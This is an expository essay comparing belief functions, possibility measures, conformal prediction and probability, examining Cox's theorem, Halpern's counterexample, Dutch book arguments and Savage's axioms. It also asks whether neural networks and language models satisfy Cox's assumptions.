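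Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the mistake was in the model of the problem, and *Zadeh Example*, part of the documentation for a statistics package, develops this defence. It assumes that each doctor considered only two diseases and that at least one doctor's diagnosis is right. "Meningitis or concussion" then gets a belief of 0.98, while the tumour has a belief of 0.0001 and a plausibility of 0.02. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, replies that Haenni solved a modified problem in which the diseases need not exclude each other. The model in the package documentation keeps them exclusive, but its weaker assumption means that agreement between the doctors can slightly reduce confidence. If both had given 0.99 to meningitis, the combined belief in it would be 0.98.

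Other researchers changed the rule itself. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several of these modified rules on a version of the example with 0.9 and 0.1. With Zadeh's original numbers, the modified rules give the following results.

| Rule | Treatment of the conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | discards it and rescales the rest | tumour 1 |
| Smets | keeps it on the empty set, in case the true disease is not on the list | tumour 0.0001, empty set 0.9999 |
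| Yager | moves it to the set of all three diseases | tumour 0.0001, uncommitted 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade | moves each conflicting product to "one or the other" | tumour 0.0001, "meningitis or concussion" 0.9801, "meningitis or tumour" and "concussion or tumour" 0.0099 each |

With Yager's rule, the result depends on the order in which reports are combined. Suppose a third doctor agrees with the one who favours meningitis. If we combine the two who disagree and then add the third, belief in meningitis is 0.99. If we combine the two who agree and then add the one who favours concussion, belief in meningitis is 0. A system that receives reports one at a time could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same reports. Discounting the sources and keeping Dempster's rule avoids this problem, so it seems the better fix when the sources are independent.

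### Possibility and necessity

A possibility measure also has two values for each event, but it needs only one number for each outcome. A possibility function π gives every outcome a degree between 0 (ruled out) and 1 (fully compatible with what we know), and at least one outcome must get 1. The possibility of an event is the largest degree among its outcomes, and its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of its negation. Probability's sum therefore becomes a maximum:

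Pos(A or B) = max(Pos(A), Pos(B)).

Every possibility measure is the plausibility of a belief function whose masses lie on nested sets, meaning that of any two sets, one contains the other. Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, call this consonance. The masses for the die are not nested, because "star" and "blank" don't overlap. The plausibilities, 4/6 and 5/6, are not a possibility function, because neither is 1. The paper describes two corrections for such cases. Dividing both values by the larger gives 0.8 for a star and 1 for a blank, while raising only the larger to 1 gives 4/6 and 1. The second correction is more informative, but the necessity of a star is still 1 − 1 = 0. The bounds for a star widen from between 1/6 and 4/6 to between 0 and 4/6, losing the evidence of the star we saw. This happens because an event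 can have positive necessity only if its possibility is 1, so a possibility measure cannot represent evidence both for and against the same event.

Possibility measures work better for a fixed unknown quantity, such as the number of the die's faces that have stars. We know this number is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so each of these has possibility 1, and 0, 5 and 6 have possibility 0. The claim that at least two faces have stars has possibility 1 and necessity 0, which is correct because nothing we have seen supports it or rules it out. A uniform distribution over the four numbers would give it a probability of 3/4.

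### Updating a possibility measure

Defenders of probability can point out that it comes with a principled rule for learning. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, argue that possibility has one too. They adapt conditions that Bissiri and colleagues used in 2016 to derive a form of Bayesian updating. Each possible value θ of the unknown quantity has a loss ℓ(θ), which is larger the worse θ fits the data. The conditions are roughly these:

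- updating on two observations in turn gives the same result as updating once on the sum of their losses;
- ruling out some values before the update gives the same result as ruling them out afterwards;
- raising the loss of a group of values lowers the group's possibility;
- a loss that is the same for every value changes nothing, and neither does adding a constant to all the losses.

If there are at least three values, they conclude, the new possibility function must be

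π(θ | y) = π(θ) exp(−wℓ(θ)) / max over all θ′ of π(θ′) exp(−wℓ(θ′)),

where y is the data and w is a positive number that the conditions do not determine. The condition on raising losses needs a small correction, because as stated it requires a strict fall. A group that contains the most possible value both before and after the change has possibility 1 both times. The condition can hold only if it concerns the group's possibility relative to the values outside it.

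Suppose we roll the die twice and get a star both times. If k faces have stars, this has probability (k/6)², which is 1/36, 4/36, 9/36 or 16/36 for k from 1 to 4. With w = 1 and the negative logarithm of this probability as the loss, we multiply the old possibilities by these numbers and divide by the largest result. The new possibilities are 1/16, 4/16, 9/16 and 1. Bayesian updating from a uniform distribution gives 1/30, 4/30, 9/30 and 16/30. The ratios are the same, but the two methods treat groups of values of k differently. The possibility that at most two faces have stars is 4/16, the larger of 1/16 and 4/16, while the probability is 5/30, the sum of 1/30 and 4/30. Setting w = 2 would have the same effect as counting each roll twice. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif show that the data do not determine which w to use.

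The result weakens the claim that only probabilities have a coherent rule for learning. It is not an argument for using possibilities, because the theorem assumes from the start that a possibility function represents the uncertainty. A second derivation in the same paper also assumes that independent information combines by multiplication. Using the minimum instead would lead to a different rule. (Cox's theorem needs a premise that excludes combination by the minimum.)

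Bychkova and colleagues claim that possibility theory resolves Zadeh's counterexample, but this depends on how we treat the diseases each doctor left out. If those have possibility 0, as the doctors' zeros suggest, then combining the doctors' values by product or by minimum gives meningitis and concussion a possibility of 0, and dividing by the largest remaining value gives the tumour a possibility of 1. Bychkova and colleagues instead get a possibility of 1 for both meningitis and concussion, which requires each doctor to give the other's diagnosis a possibility of 1.

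### Conformal prediction

So far, the masses and possibilities have come from someone's judgement of the evidence. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, derives similar numbers from a learned system's past errors. It outputs a set of answers that contains the true answer with a chosen frequency.

Take a classifier that gives a new patient probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for diseases A, B and C. The developers have nine other cases with known diagnoses that they did not use for training. The most common version of the method works as follows:

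1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits a case, for example 1 minus the probability the classifier gave it.
2. Compute the score of the true diagnosis in each of the nine cases. Suppose the results are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.90.
3. Compute the score of each candidate for the new patient, which is 0.5 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.8 for C.
4. Give each candidate a p-value, the fraction of all ten scores (the nine and its own) that are at least as large as its own. A gets 4/10, B gets 3/10 and C gets 2/10.
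5. Choose an error rate α and output every candidate whose p-value exceeds it. With α = 0.2, the set is {A, B}.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − α if the ten cases are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution would be the same in any order. The new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores, so there is at most a 20% chance that its score is one of the two largest, which would give it a p-value of at most 0.2. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, but it fails if the hospital buys a different scanner or starts treating a different population.

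The guarantee holds for any distribution of cases and any score. The classifier's outputs need not be accurate, or even be probabilities, because the method uses them only to rank answers. A poor classifier makes the sets larger but does not raise the error rate above the guaranteed level. A learned system can therefore offer a guarantee about frequencies without representing its uncertainty with probabilities.

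However, the guarantee does not apply to an individual patient. *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction* (Cella and Martin, 2020) defines the probability of coverage as an average over random draws of both the earlier cases and the new one. If one patient in ten has an unusual anatomy, the sets could be wrong for all of these patients and still achieve 90% coverage by being right for everyone else. A doctor who knows that a patient has this anatomy should not rely on the 90% figure.

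Cella and Martin treat the p-values as a possibility function, which extends the method from sets to arbitrary events. This requires the largest p-value to be 1. With a finite list of classes it may fall below 1, and *Valid inferential models for prediction in supervised learning problems* (2021) notes that the construction is then less straightforward. In the example, raising A's value to 1 gives possibilities of 1, 0.3 and 0.2. "B or C" has possibility 0.3, so A has necessity 0.7. Under the corresponding credal set, {A} has a lower probability of 0.7 and {A, B} has 0.8, so {A, B} is the smallest set to which every distribution in the credal set assigns at least 0.8. This matches the conformal set, and Caprio and colleagues prove that the agreement holds in general.

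The possibilities also have a guarantee. For any fixed event, at most a fraction α of all cases are ones in which the event is true but has possibility α or less. This holds because the true answer in any such case has a p-value of at most α. Cella and Martin argue that no single probability distribution can achieve this for every event without information about the true distribution, and they compare their argument to the false confidence theorem in statistics. But a necessity of 0.7 for A does not mean that A is right for 70% of the patients who get that value. If "B or C" had possibility 0.3 for three patients in ten, the guarantee would allow A to be wrong for all of them.

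### How the schemes are related

Every belief function determines a credal set, which contains all the distributions that give each event a probability at least as high as its belief. For the die, the probability of a star ranges from 1/6 to 4/6 across this set. If a belief function is a probability distribution, its masses are on single outcomes, and if its plausibility is a possibility measure, they are on nested sets.

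Not every credal set comes from a belief function. Suppose three experts each rule out a different one of the diseases A, B and C, and give 1/2 to each of the other two. Each disease then has a lower probability of 0, and each pair has a lower probability of 1/2. A belief function with these values would need a mass of 1/2 on each of the three pairs, for a total of 1.5, but masses must sum to 1.

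The lower probabilities of the three doctors in the previous section form a belief function, with masses of 0.2 on each disease, 0.2 on "A or B", and 0.1 on each of the other pairs. Its credal set contains every distribution within the doctors' bounds, not only the averages of their opinions.

| Scheme | Values per event | Additive? | Total ignorance | Combining independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
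| Probability distribution | one | yes | no separate representation; often a uniform distribution | Bayes' theorem |
| Credal set | two, the lower and upper probabilities | each member is, the bounds are not | all distributions | no standard rule; conditioning every member handles new evidence |
| Belief function | two, belief and plausibility | only if all mass is on single outcomes | all mass on the full set of outcomes | Dempster's rule, or a repair such as Yager's |
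| Possibility measure | two, necessity and possibility | no; possibility takes the maximum | possibility 1 for every outcome | multiply, then divide by the largest value |
| Conformal prediction | none; one p-value per outcome, which determines the output set | no | every outcome is in the set | none built in |

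## What does Cox's theorem assume, and do learned systems meet the assumptions?

The claim that probability is the only consistent way to reason under uncertainty usually rests on a theorem Richard Cox published in 1946. The physicist Edwin Jaynes made it central to his book on probability, and in 1988 the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman called it the "strongest argument for use of standard (Bayesian) probability theory". It remains popular. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) concludes that anyone who accepts Cox's assumptions is "de facto forced to accept probability", and de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, argues that any alternative to Bayesian machine learning would violate Cox's axioms. Both claims depend on Cox's assumptions, which mathematicians took nearly fifty years to state in full.

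### The theorem

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, starts from a set Ω of possible outcomes. For any events U and V, where U is not empty, the agent has a real number Bel(V | U), its degree of belief in V given U. (Bel can be any such measure, not just a belief function.) Cox made two main assumptions:

- there is a function S such that Bel(not V | U) = S(Bel(V | U));
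- there is a function F such that Bel(V and V′ | U) = F(Bel(V′ | V and U), Bel(V | U)).

Cox's theorem assumes that belief in "not V" is a function S of belief in V alone, and that belief in "V and V′" is a function F of only belief in V and belief in V′ given V. The same S and F must work for all events. Probabilities satisfy both assumptions, with S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy. Conversely, according to the informal version of the theorem, if S and F exist, some continuous one-to-one function g turns Bel, the measure of belief, into a probability.

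Cox's theorem shows only that numbers that meet its assumptions can be rescaled into probabilities, so the numbers themselves need not be additive. Suppose a diagnostic system reports the square of each probability, so that diseases A, B and C get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It reports 0.25 for "B or C", although 0.09 + 0.04 is 0.13. But F is still multiplication, S(x) is (1 − √x)², and taking square roots recovers the probabilities.

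### From nested sets to multiplication

The proof compares two ways of working out the same belief. Take four nested sets: all the cards in a pack, the red cards, the hearts and the ace of hearts. Write x for the belief in the ace of hearts given a heart, y for a heart given a red card, and z for a red card given any card. To find the belief in the ace of hearts given any card, we can combine y and z first, which gives F(x, F(y, z)), or x and y first, which gives F(F(x, y), z). The answers must agree:

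F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

This property is called associativity. Cox showed that if F is associative and has continuous second derivatives, it is multiplication on some scale. Assume also that F increases in both arguments. Write F₁ and F₂ for its derivatives with respect to its first and second arguments, G for F₂/F₁, and v for F(y, z). The argument then runs as follows:

1. Differentiate the equation with respect to x and with respect to y, and divide one result by the other. This gives G(x, v) F₁(y, z) = G(x, y).
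2. Multiply both sides by G(y, z), which gives G(x, v) F₂(y, z) = G(x, y) G(y, z).
3. The derivative of G(x, v) F₁(y, z) with respect to z equals the derivative of G(x, v) F₂(y, z) with respect to y. The first is 0, because G(x, y) does not contain z. So G(x, y) G(y, z) does not depend on y, which is possible only if G(x, y) = rH(x)/H(y) for some function H and constant r.
4. Substituting this gives F₁(y, z) = H(v)/H(y) and F₂(y, z) = rH(v)/H(z). If L is a function whose derivative is 1/H, then L(F(y, z)) = L(y) + rL(z) + a constant, and associativity requires r = 1.
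5. Set f = exp(L). Then f(F(y, z)) is a constant times f(y) f(z), and the constant is 1 if f gives certainty the value 1.

Negation needs a similar argument. On the new scale, S must satisfy S(S(y)) = y, because a double negation cancels, and

y S(x/y) = S(x) S(S(y)/S(x)),

which comes from working out the belief in a conjunction such as "V and not V′" in two ways. The solutions are S(x) = (1 − xᵐ)^(1/m) for positive m. Raising every value to the power m turns S into 1 − x and leaves multiplication unchanged. Additivity follows because we can write "or" using "and" and "not".

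The 0.7 and 0.6 that a system gave to "the claim is supported" and "the claim is not supported" could be probabilities on another scale, even though they add up to 1.3. Raising each to the power m = 1.62 gives 0.56 and 0.44, which add up to 1. But the same exponent would have to work for all the system's answers, and a system that used the original numbers as prices would still lose 0.30 by buying both tickets, because it would pay 1.30 and only one ticket would pay out 1.

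### Where the proof has a gap

Comparing the two routes proves associativity only for values of x, y and z that occur together in some chain of nested sets. A finite domain has only finitely many such chains, but the next step differentiates the equation, so it needs associativity for all values in a range.

The mathematician Jeff Paris closed this gap in 1994 with a density assumption. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, there must be four nested sets whose three conditional beliefs, each set given the next larger one, come as close to those numbers as we like. No finite domain satisfies this assumption. Terenin and Draper (2015) point out in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* that it excludes even a roll of two fair dice. The dice have 36 equally likely outcomes, so no conditional probability lies strictly between 35/36 and 1.

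Halpern at first wrote that Cox had overlooked the problem. He withdrew this claim after Paul Snow pointed out that Cox had explicitly assumed associativity for all values. But Halpern thinks this assumption makes the theorem less convincing, because associativity and smoothness produce multiplication even without the rule about conjunctions, so much of the conclusion is already assumed.

### Halpern's twelve points

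The gap affects the theorem's conclusion as well as the rigour of its proof. *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern 2011, first published as a conference paper in 1996) describes a domain of twelve weighted points, in four groups of three, where S and F exist but no change of scale produces a probability.

| Group | Weights | First point, given the first two | First two, given all three | First point, given all three |
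|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 (× 10⁴) | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 (× 10⁸) | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 (× 10¹⁸) | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

Beliefs are ratios of weights, with one exception. When the condition includes all of group 4, Halpern moves a small weight, δ × 10¹⁸, from the group's first point to its second. He chooses δ small enough that this change never reverses the order of two unequal beliefs.

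In each row, F combines the third and fourth columns to give the last. Groups 2 and 4 therefore give

F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19,

while groups 1 and 3 give

F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19.

An associative F would give the same result both times, so no associative F fits these beliefs. Multiplication is associative, and rescaling does not change that, so no rescaling can turn these beliefs into probabilities. Yet Halpern proves that some F does fit them, and that this F can be infinitely differentiable and strictly increasing. Cox's comparison of routes does not rule out this F, because 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 never occur together in one chain of four nested sets.

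Halpern's counterexample refutes the theorem for finite domains, but it gives little support to alternatives to probability. For any single condition, the degrees of belief in it form an ordinary additive distribution. They break the probability rules only in how beliefs under different conditions relate to each other, and they never differ from the original ratios by more than δ. Halpern conjectures that every Bel satisfying Cox's assumptions is in some sense close to a probability on some scale. He does not suggest giving up probability, which he says has many other justifications.

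### A scheme with three values

In 1990, Didier Dubois and Henri Prade published an example that differs much more from probability. They let F(x, y) be the smaller of x and y, and S(x) be 1 − x. A simple scheme of this kind gives an event 1 if it is certain, 0 if it is impossible, and 1/2 if it is open. With three possible diseases, "A", "A or B" and "A given A or B" all get 1/2. This satisfies the conjunction rule, because the smaller of 1/2 and 1/2 is 1/2. If g turned these values into probabilities, g(1/2) would have to equal its own square, so it would be 0 or 1, but those values already belong to impossible and certain events.

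Cox excludes this three-valued scheme by requiring F to have second derivatives, and Paris excludes it by requiring F to be strictly increasing. Strict increase is a reasonable requirement for an agent that needs fine distinctions, since the three-valued scheme classifies both one head and a hundred heads in a row as open. But the scheme is consistent, and a program that sorts mathematical claims into proved, refuted and open might not need finer distinctions.

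Popular statements of the theorem often omit the condition. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) calls probability the "unique and only consistent extension of logic to partial truths". Its listed assumptions are that beliefs are real numbers, that they reduce to classical logic when everything is certain, and that equivalent lines of reasoning give the same result. It adds that belief in a statement determines belief in its negation. The three-valued scheme satisfies all of these.

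*The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) makes a different mistake. It derives possibility measures from Cox-style axioms by setting F to the minimum. But the axioms also require a function that gives the value of a statement's negation from the value of the statement, and possibility measures have no such function. For the die with three unseen faces, "at least two faces have stars" and "at most four faces have stars" both have possibility 1, but the negation of the first has possibility 1 and the negation of the second has possibility 0.

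### Repairs and their costs

Halpern describes several ways to restore the theorem.

| Added assumption | Cost |
|---|---|
| F is associative, and S satisfies its two equations, for all numbers between 0 and 1 | It restricts F and S at values that no event has, and the longer equation for S has little intuitive appeal |
| The agent's beliefs extend to a sequence of fair coin tosses, where they satisfy density | The agent needs beliefs about events it has no interest in, and these must obey the same rules |
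| One F and one S apply in every domain, and the domains together satisfy density | We can no longer assess a single domain by itself |

Halpern knew of no version of Cox's theorem that allows only finitely many degrees of belief. Nir Friedman suggested another repair, which is to assume that essentially no two conditional beliefs are equal. This might work, but it would rule out uniform distributions.

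Requiring one rule for all domains seems the most reasonable repair for a general-purpose system. Suppose an agent with Halpern's F also reasons about a bag of 19 marbles. Eleven are glass, five of the glass ones are red, and three of the red glass ones are striped. If the agent bases its beliefs on these counts, 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 now occur in one chain, and its belief in drawing a striped red glass marble would have to be both (3 − δ)/19 and 3/19. So it cannot use the same F for the marbles and the twelve points.

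Terenin and Draper replace density with an axiom about repetition. If the theory applies to one roll of a die, it must also apply to a pair of rolls, and F must combine the beliefs about the two. Such independent copies supply the triples that a finite domain lacks. However, the axioms are not quite sufficient, because the three-valued scheme satisfies all five on any finite domain. In that scheme, a pair of events is certain if both are certain, impossible if either is impossible, and otherwise open. Terenin and Draper say they prove that F is strictly increasing, but they show only that it increases somewhere, so strict increase has to be a further assumption.

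They also list finite-domain versions by other researchers, including one by Kevin Knuth and John Skilling that relies on symmetries. *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles* (2026) derives a wider class of measures called quasi-probabilities, which can be negative and include probabilities as a special case.

### One number, and a ranking of everything

All these versions of Cox's theorem assume that each plausibility is a single real number, which rules out credal sets. Lower probabilities are single numbers, but they don't fit the theorem either. In the example of the three doctors, diseases B and C both have a lower probability of 0.2, but "not B" has 0.5 and "not C" has 0.6, so no function S can give the lower probability of a negation from that of the disease. A defender of credal sets can accept every step of Cox's proof and reply that a lower probability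 was never meant to determine the lower probability of the negation.

Supporters of the theorem recognised this early. In 1986, Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz, in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, broke its assumptions into seven properties, in order to find which one each rival theory gives up. For belief functions, they chose the assumption that every well-defined proposition has a degree of belief. In an example from Shafer, Fred says that the streets are slippery. He is truthful 80% of the time, and otherwise says whatever comes to mind. The belief that the streets are slippery is 0.8 and the plausibility is 1. Bayes' theorem also needs the prior probability r that they are slippery and the probability s that a careless statement is right:

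p = (0.8r + 0.2rs) / (0.8r + 0.2rs + 0.2(1 − r)(1 − s)).

The answer is 0.9 if r and s are both 0.5, but 0.5 if r is 0.1 instead. Cox's theorem assumes that r exists, so it doesn't help someone who has no grounds for choosing r.

*Not Bayes* argues that such derivations are circular because their conditions already contain the probability calculus. That seems fair for the assumption that a single number represents plausibility, but less fair for the conjunction rule, which assumes only that some function F exists. It isn't obvious from this that F is multiplication.

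If plausibilities are real numbers, then any two propositions must also be comparable, meaning that one is more plausible or both are equally plausible. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) lists comparability among Cox's "basic consistency requirements". But an agent does not contradict itself if it leaves diseases A and B unranked because one doctor thinks A is more likely and another thinks B is. According to Halpern, Jaynes admitted in an appendix that partially ranked plausibilities might be a reasonable alternative.

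Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, assumes neither real numbers nor a complete ranking. He considers the plausibility of one logical formula, the query, given another, the premise, and makes four requirements:

- replacing a formula with a logically equivalent one changes nothing;
- neither does defining a new symbol;
- neither does adding a consistent premise that shares no symbols with the query or the existing premise;
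- if the premise and A together imply B, but the premise and B do not imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

From these he proves that plausibilities correspond to probabilities, and he derives their values. Each probability is the number of ways to make both the premise and the query true, divided by the number of ways to make the premise true.

This answers the objection about single numbers, but the theorem also depends heavily on the requirement about unrelated premises. "The first toss is heads" and "the second toss is heads" are different symbols. If the premise does not connect them, learning the first cannot change the plausibility of the second, and after a thousand heads the next toss still has probability 1/2. For the coin with two possible biases, a first head should raise the probability of a second from 1/2 to 5/8. To get 5/8, someone has to add formulas that link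 each toss to a hidden bias. Van Horn leaves open whether all background knowledge can take the form of such a premise. Nobody knows how to write such a premise for a neural network, whose background knowledge is spread over millions of weights.

### Classical logic

In *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* (2004), the philosopher Mark Colyvan argues that the theorem cannot show that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty, because it relies on logical assumptions such as the law of excluded middle. Under this law, every proposition is either true or false, so "V or not V" is always certain.

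Vague statements make this doubtful. A doctor who knows that a tumour is exactly 3 cm across may still be unsure whether it is large, and no further measurement would help. Some philosophers deny that "it is large or it is not large" is certainly true. Horvitz and colleagues require propositions to be clear enough that someone who knew everything could say whether they were true, and "more than 4 cm across" passes this test. Colyvan (2008), in *Is Probability the Only Coherent Approach to Uncertainty?*, rejects such assumptions and gives examples of uncertainty that he considers non-probabilistic. One textbook holds that imprecise language is "usually relatively easy to remove with a bit of clear thinking", and *Being Vague about Risk Assessment* recounts his reply that this sentence itself contains at least four vague terms.

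The objection shows that the theorem depends on classical logic, but it is a limited argument against probability. Some philosophers keep probability and adapt it to a weaker logic. Engineers can often replace a vague term with a threshold, though this is harder for "harmful" than for "large" when describing a tumour.

### Do neural networks meet the assumptions?

To apply the theorem to a network, we first have to say which of its numbers is Bel. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes a language model's output probabilities from the probabilities the model states in words. It also notes that some of the output probability goes to text that expresses none of the answers under consideration.

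Whichever number we choose may vary with the wording, because a language model takes text as its input, whereas Bel takes an event. If two wordings of the same claim get 0.7 and 0.5, the model's answers do not define Bel, so S and F cannot be applied. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each prompt as a separate estimate of a quantity defined over the same possible states of the world. If the answers fit no single probability measure, either the model's beliefs break the axioms or the prompts do not elicit them faithfully. Better prompts might reveal coherent beliefs, but we would need experiments to find out.

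Logical equivalence poses a problem for any system with limited computing power. Equivalent statements describe the same event, so Bel must give them the same value. Since 8,051 = 83 × 97, "8,051 is prime" is the impossible event and must get 0. A network that has not found the factors might sensibly give it 0.2, which is roughly the share of odd numbers of that size that are prime. Checking equivalence by trying every combination of truth values takes 2ⁿ cases for n elementary claims, and nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. (Logical induction, a theory of credences in unproved mathematical claims, relaxes this assumption.)

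We can test for S and F without assuming additivity. If a network gives 0.7 to each of two claims but gives their negations 0.6 and 0.3, it has no S. Testing for F also requires conditional beliefs. If a network gives 0.6 to both V and W, and 0.5 to both V′ given V and W′ given W, then F requires it to give "V and V′" the same value as "W and W′". If the two values differ, the network has no F. A softmax guarantees neither function, because it makes beliefs additive only within a single query. The beliefs in Halpern's example are also additive only under each single condition, but their mismatch is at most δ, while a network's could be large.

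Finite precision also breaks the assumptions, but usually does little harm. A common 16-bit format has about 15,000 values between 0 and 1, so density fails. Rounding also breaks associativity. Suppose a system rounds every belief to a whole percentage and combines 0.35, 0.45 and 0.60 by multiplication. Starting with the first two gives 0.16 and then 0.10, while starting with the last two gives 0.27 and then 0.09. For most decisions, a difference of one percentage point hardly matters. But this system would round a 0.4% chance of disaster to 0, and it would stay at 0 however many more beliefs were multiplied in.

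Some networks violate Cox's assumptions by design. Manchingal's classifiers output belief functions, so belief in "cat" does not determine belief in "not cat", and the function S that Cox assumes between the two does not exist. The theorem therefore does not apply to these networks, but that is no evidence that they reason badly.

### What a coherent system could still get wrong

A system could meet every assumption and still reason badly. In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2013) accepts the premises for the sake of argument and points out that little follows from them. For example, a system with six pieces of evidence might condition its belief in a conclusion on any of 64 combinations of that evidence. The axioms allow these 64 conditional probabilities to take any values strictly between 0 and 1.

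Davis gives an example in which people who don't know that all Roman Catholic priests are male see photographs of eleven priests, all men. One model starts by giving "all priests are male" and "all priests are female" a probability of 0.1 each, and spreads the remaining 0.8 evenly over the possible proportions of men. After the photographs, the probability that all 400,000 priests are male is 0.6. Another model treats each priest as independently male or female with probability 1/2, so the probability that all are male is only 2^(−399,989) after the photographs. This model is absurd for priests, but it is about right for the claim that every baby born in Brazil last year was male. Both models obey the axioms, so Cox's theorem does not help to choose between them, even though using the wrong one would be a worse error than many violations of the axioms.

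Davis also doubts that people have a stable probability for each proposition before someone asks for it, since different ways of asking produce different numbers. The same doubt applies to language models whose answers vary with the wording. But Davis grants that when there is a well-grounded probabilistic model, the standard rules will generally do better than other ways of combining its numbers.

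For engineers, the main practical use of Cox's theorem is to justify multiplying probabilities instead of combining them by another rule, such as taking the minimum. Suppose a hospital's software estimates a 0.3 probability of a disease and a 0.5 probability of complications given the disease. Multiplying gives a 0.15 probability of both. If a better treatment cuts the probability of complications to 0.3, the product falls to 0.09, but the minimum stays at 0.3. Cox's argument is a good reason to multiply here, because the software already uses single numbers and needs fine distinctions. It does not show that the network behind the software represents its uncertainty with single numbers, or that the hospital would be wrong to ask for a range.

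## Do arguments from betting and choice force an agent to use probabilities?

Cox's theorem assumes that a single number measures each belief. Arguments from betting and choice start from an agent's behaviour instead. They are meant to show that an agent whose choices fit no probability distribution will do badly by its own standards. If they succeed, they apply to any learned system that acts, whatever its internal state.

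### The smallest Dutch book

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in both a claim A and its negation, and treats each credence as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if that claim is true. A bookmaker can sell the agent both tickets for a total of 1.2 and pay out only 1, so the agent loses 0.2 whether or not A is true.

If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent for 0.8. The agent would have to pay out 1 and would again lose 0.2. Only credences that sum to 1 avoid both losses.

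Additivity follows in the same way. Let X and Y be claims that cannot both be true, and let the agent's credences in X, Y and "X or Y" be x, y and z. A ticket on "X or Y" pays the same as separate tickets on X and Y together. If z is less than x + y, the bookmaker buys the combined ticket from the agent for z and sells the agent the separate tickets for x + y. The payouts cancel and the agent loses x + y − z. If z is greater than x + y, the bookmaker reverses both trades.

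This is the Dutch book theorem, which de Finetti published in 1937. Its converse also holds, and *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* notes that it follows easily from expected values. If an agent's prices come from a probability distribution, every bet at those prices has an expected value of 0 under that distribution, so every combination of those bets does too. A combination with an expected value of 0 cannot lose in every outcome.

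The theorem also assumes that the agent's price for a ticket doesn't depend on the tickets it already holds. An agent that had bought the ticket on A for 0.6 could decline the other ticket after noticing that holding both would guarantee a loss. A program that quotes prices automatically to many customers fits the assumption better than an agent that plans its purchases together.

### One price or two

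The argument depends on the premise that the agent has one price at which it will both buy and sell a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this explicit in its account of the betting interpretation, which defines an agent's credence in X as the number α at which it is indifferent between two bets, one that wins 1 − α if X is true and loses α otherwise, and one with the wins and losses swapped. An agent with no such number has no credence in this sense, so the theorem does not apply to it.

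An agent might be willing to buy a ticket on A or on not-A for 0.4 or less, and to sell either for 0.6 or more. As the coin example showed, buying both tickets is safe when the prices sum to less than 1, and here they sum to at most 0.8. Selling both is also safe, because the bookmaker pays at least 1.2 and receives 1. If the agent buys a ticket on A for 0.4 and sells one on not-A for 0.6, it gains 1.2 if A is true and loses 0.8 if A is false, so a loss is possible but not certain.

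No other combination of trades does better for the bookmaker. If A has a probability of 0.5, each ticket is worth 0.5 on average, so every purchase at 0.4 and every sale at 0.6 has a positive expected value for the agent. The agent must therefore gain money in at least one outcome from any combination of these trades.

This proof uses a probability distribution, but the agent doesn't need to have it as its credence. A probability of 0.45 or 0.55 for A would have worked equally well. An agent with separate buying and selling prices is safe from a Dutch book if at least one distribution fits between them. De Finetti's premise makes the two prices equal, so only one distribution can fit.

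The Dutch book theorem is therefore a good argument against using 0.6 and 0.6 as two-way prices, but not against ranges. Someone who wants to rule out ranges has to explain why an agent must be willing to trade at every price. An agent with a single credence always finds at least one side of a bet acceptable, because the two sides have opposite expected values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an agent who has suspended judgement should be able to refuse both sides.

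### Savage's route from preferences to probability

The statistician Leonard Savage avoided betting prices in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from preferences between acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every state of the world. In simplified form, his main axioms are these:

- Completeness and transitivity: the agent can compare any two acts, and if it likes f at least as much as g, and g at least as much as h, it likes f at least as much as h.
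- The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequences whenever an event E is false, the preference between them depends only on their consequences when E is true.
- The agent's preference between two consequences is the same whichever event they depend on.
- If the agent would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, it would do so for any prize.
- The agent prefers some consequence to some other.
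- For any strict preference, the agent can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing an act's consequence there would not reverse the preference.

Savage then defined one event as more probable than another if the agent would rather bet on it to win the same prize. Because the agent's preferences are complete, this definition ranks all events. The sure-thing principle gives the ranking a form of additivity. If C overlaps with neither A nor B, then "A or C" is more probable than "B or C" exactly when A is more probable than B, because both bets pay the same when C happens.

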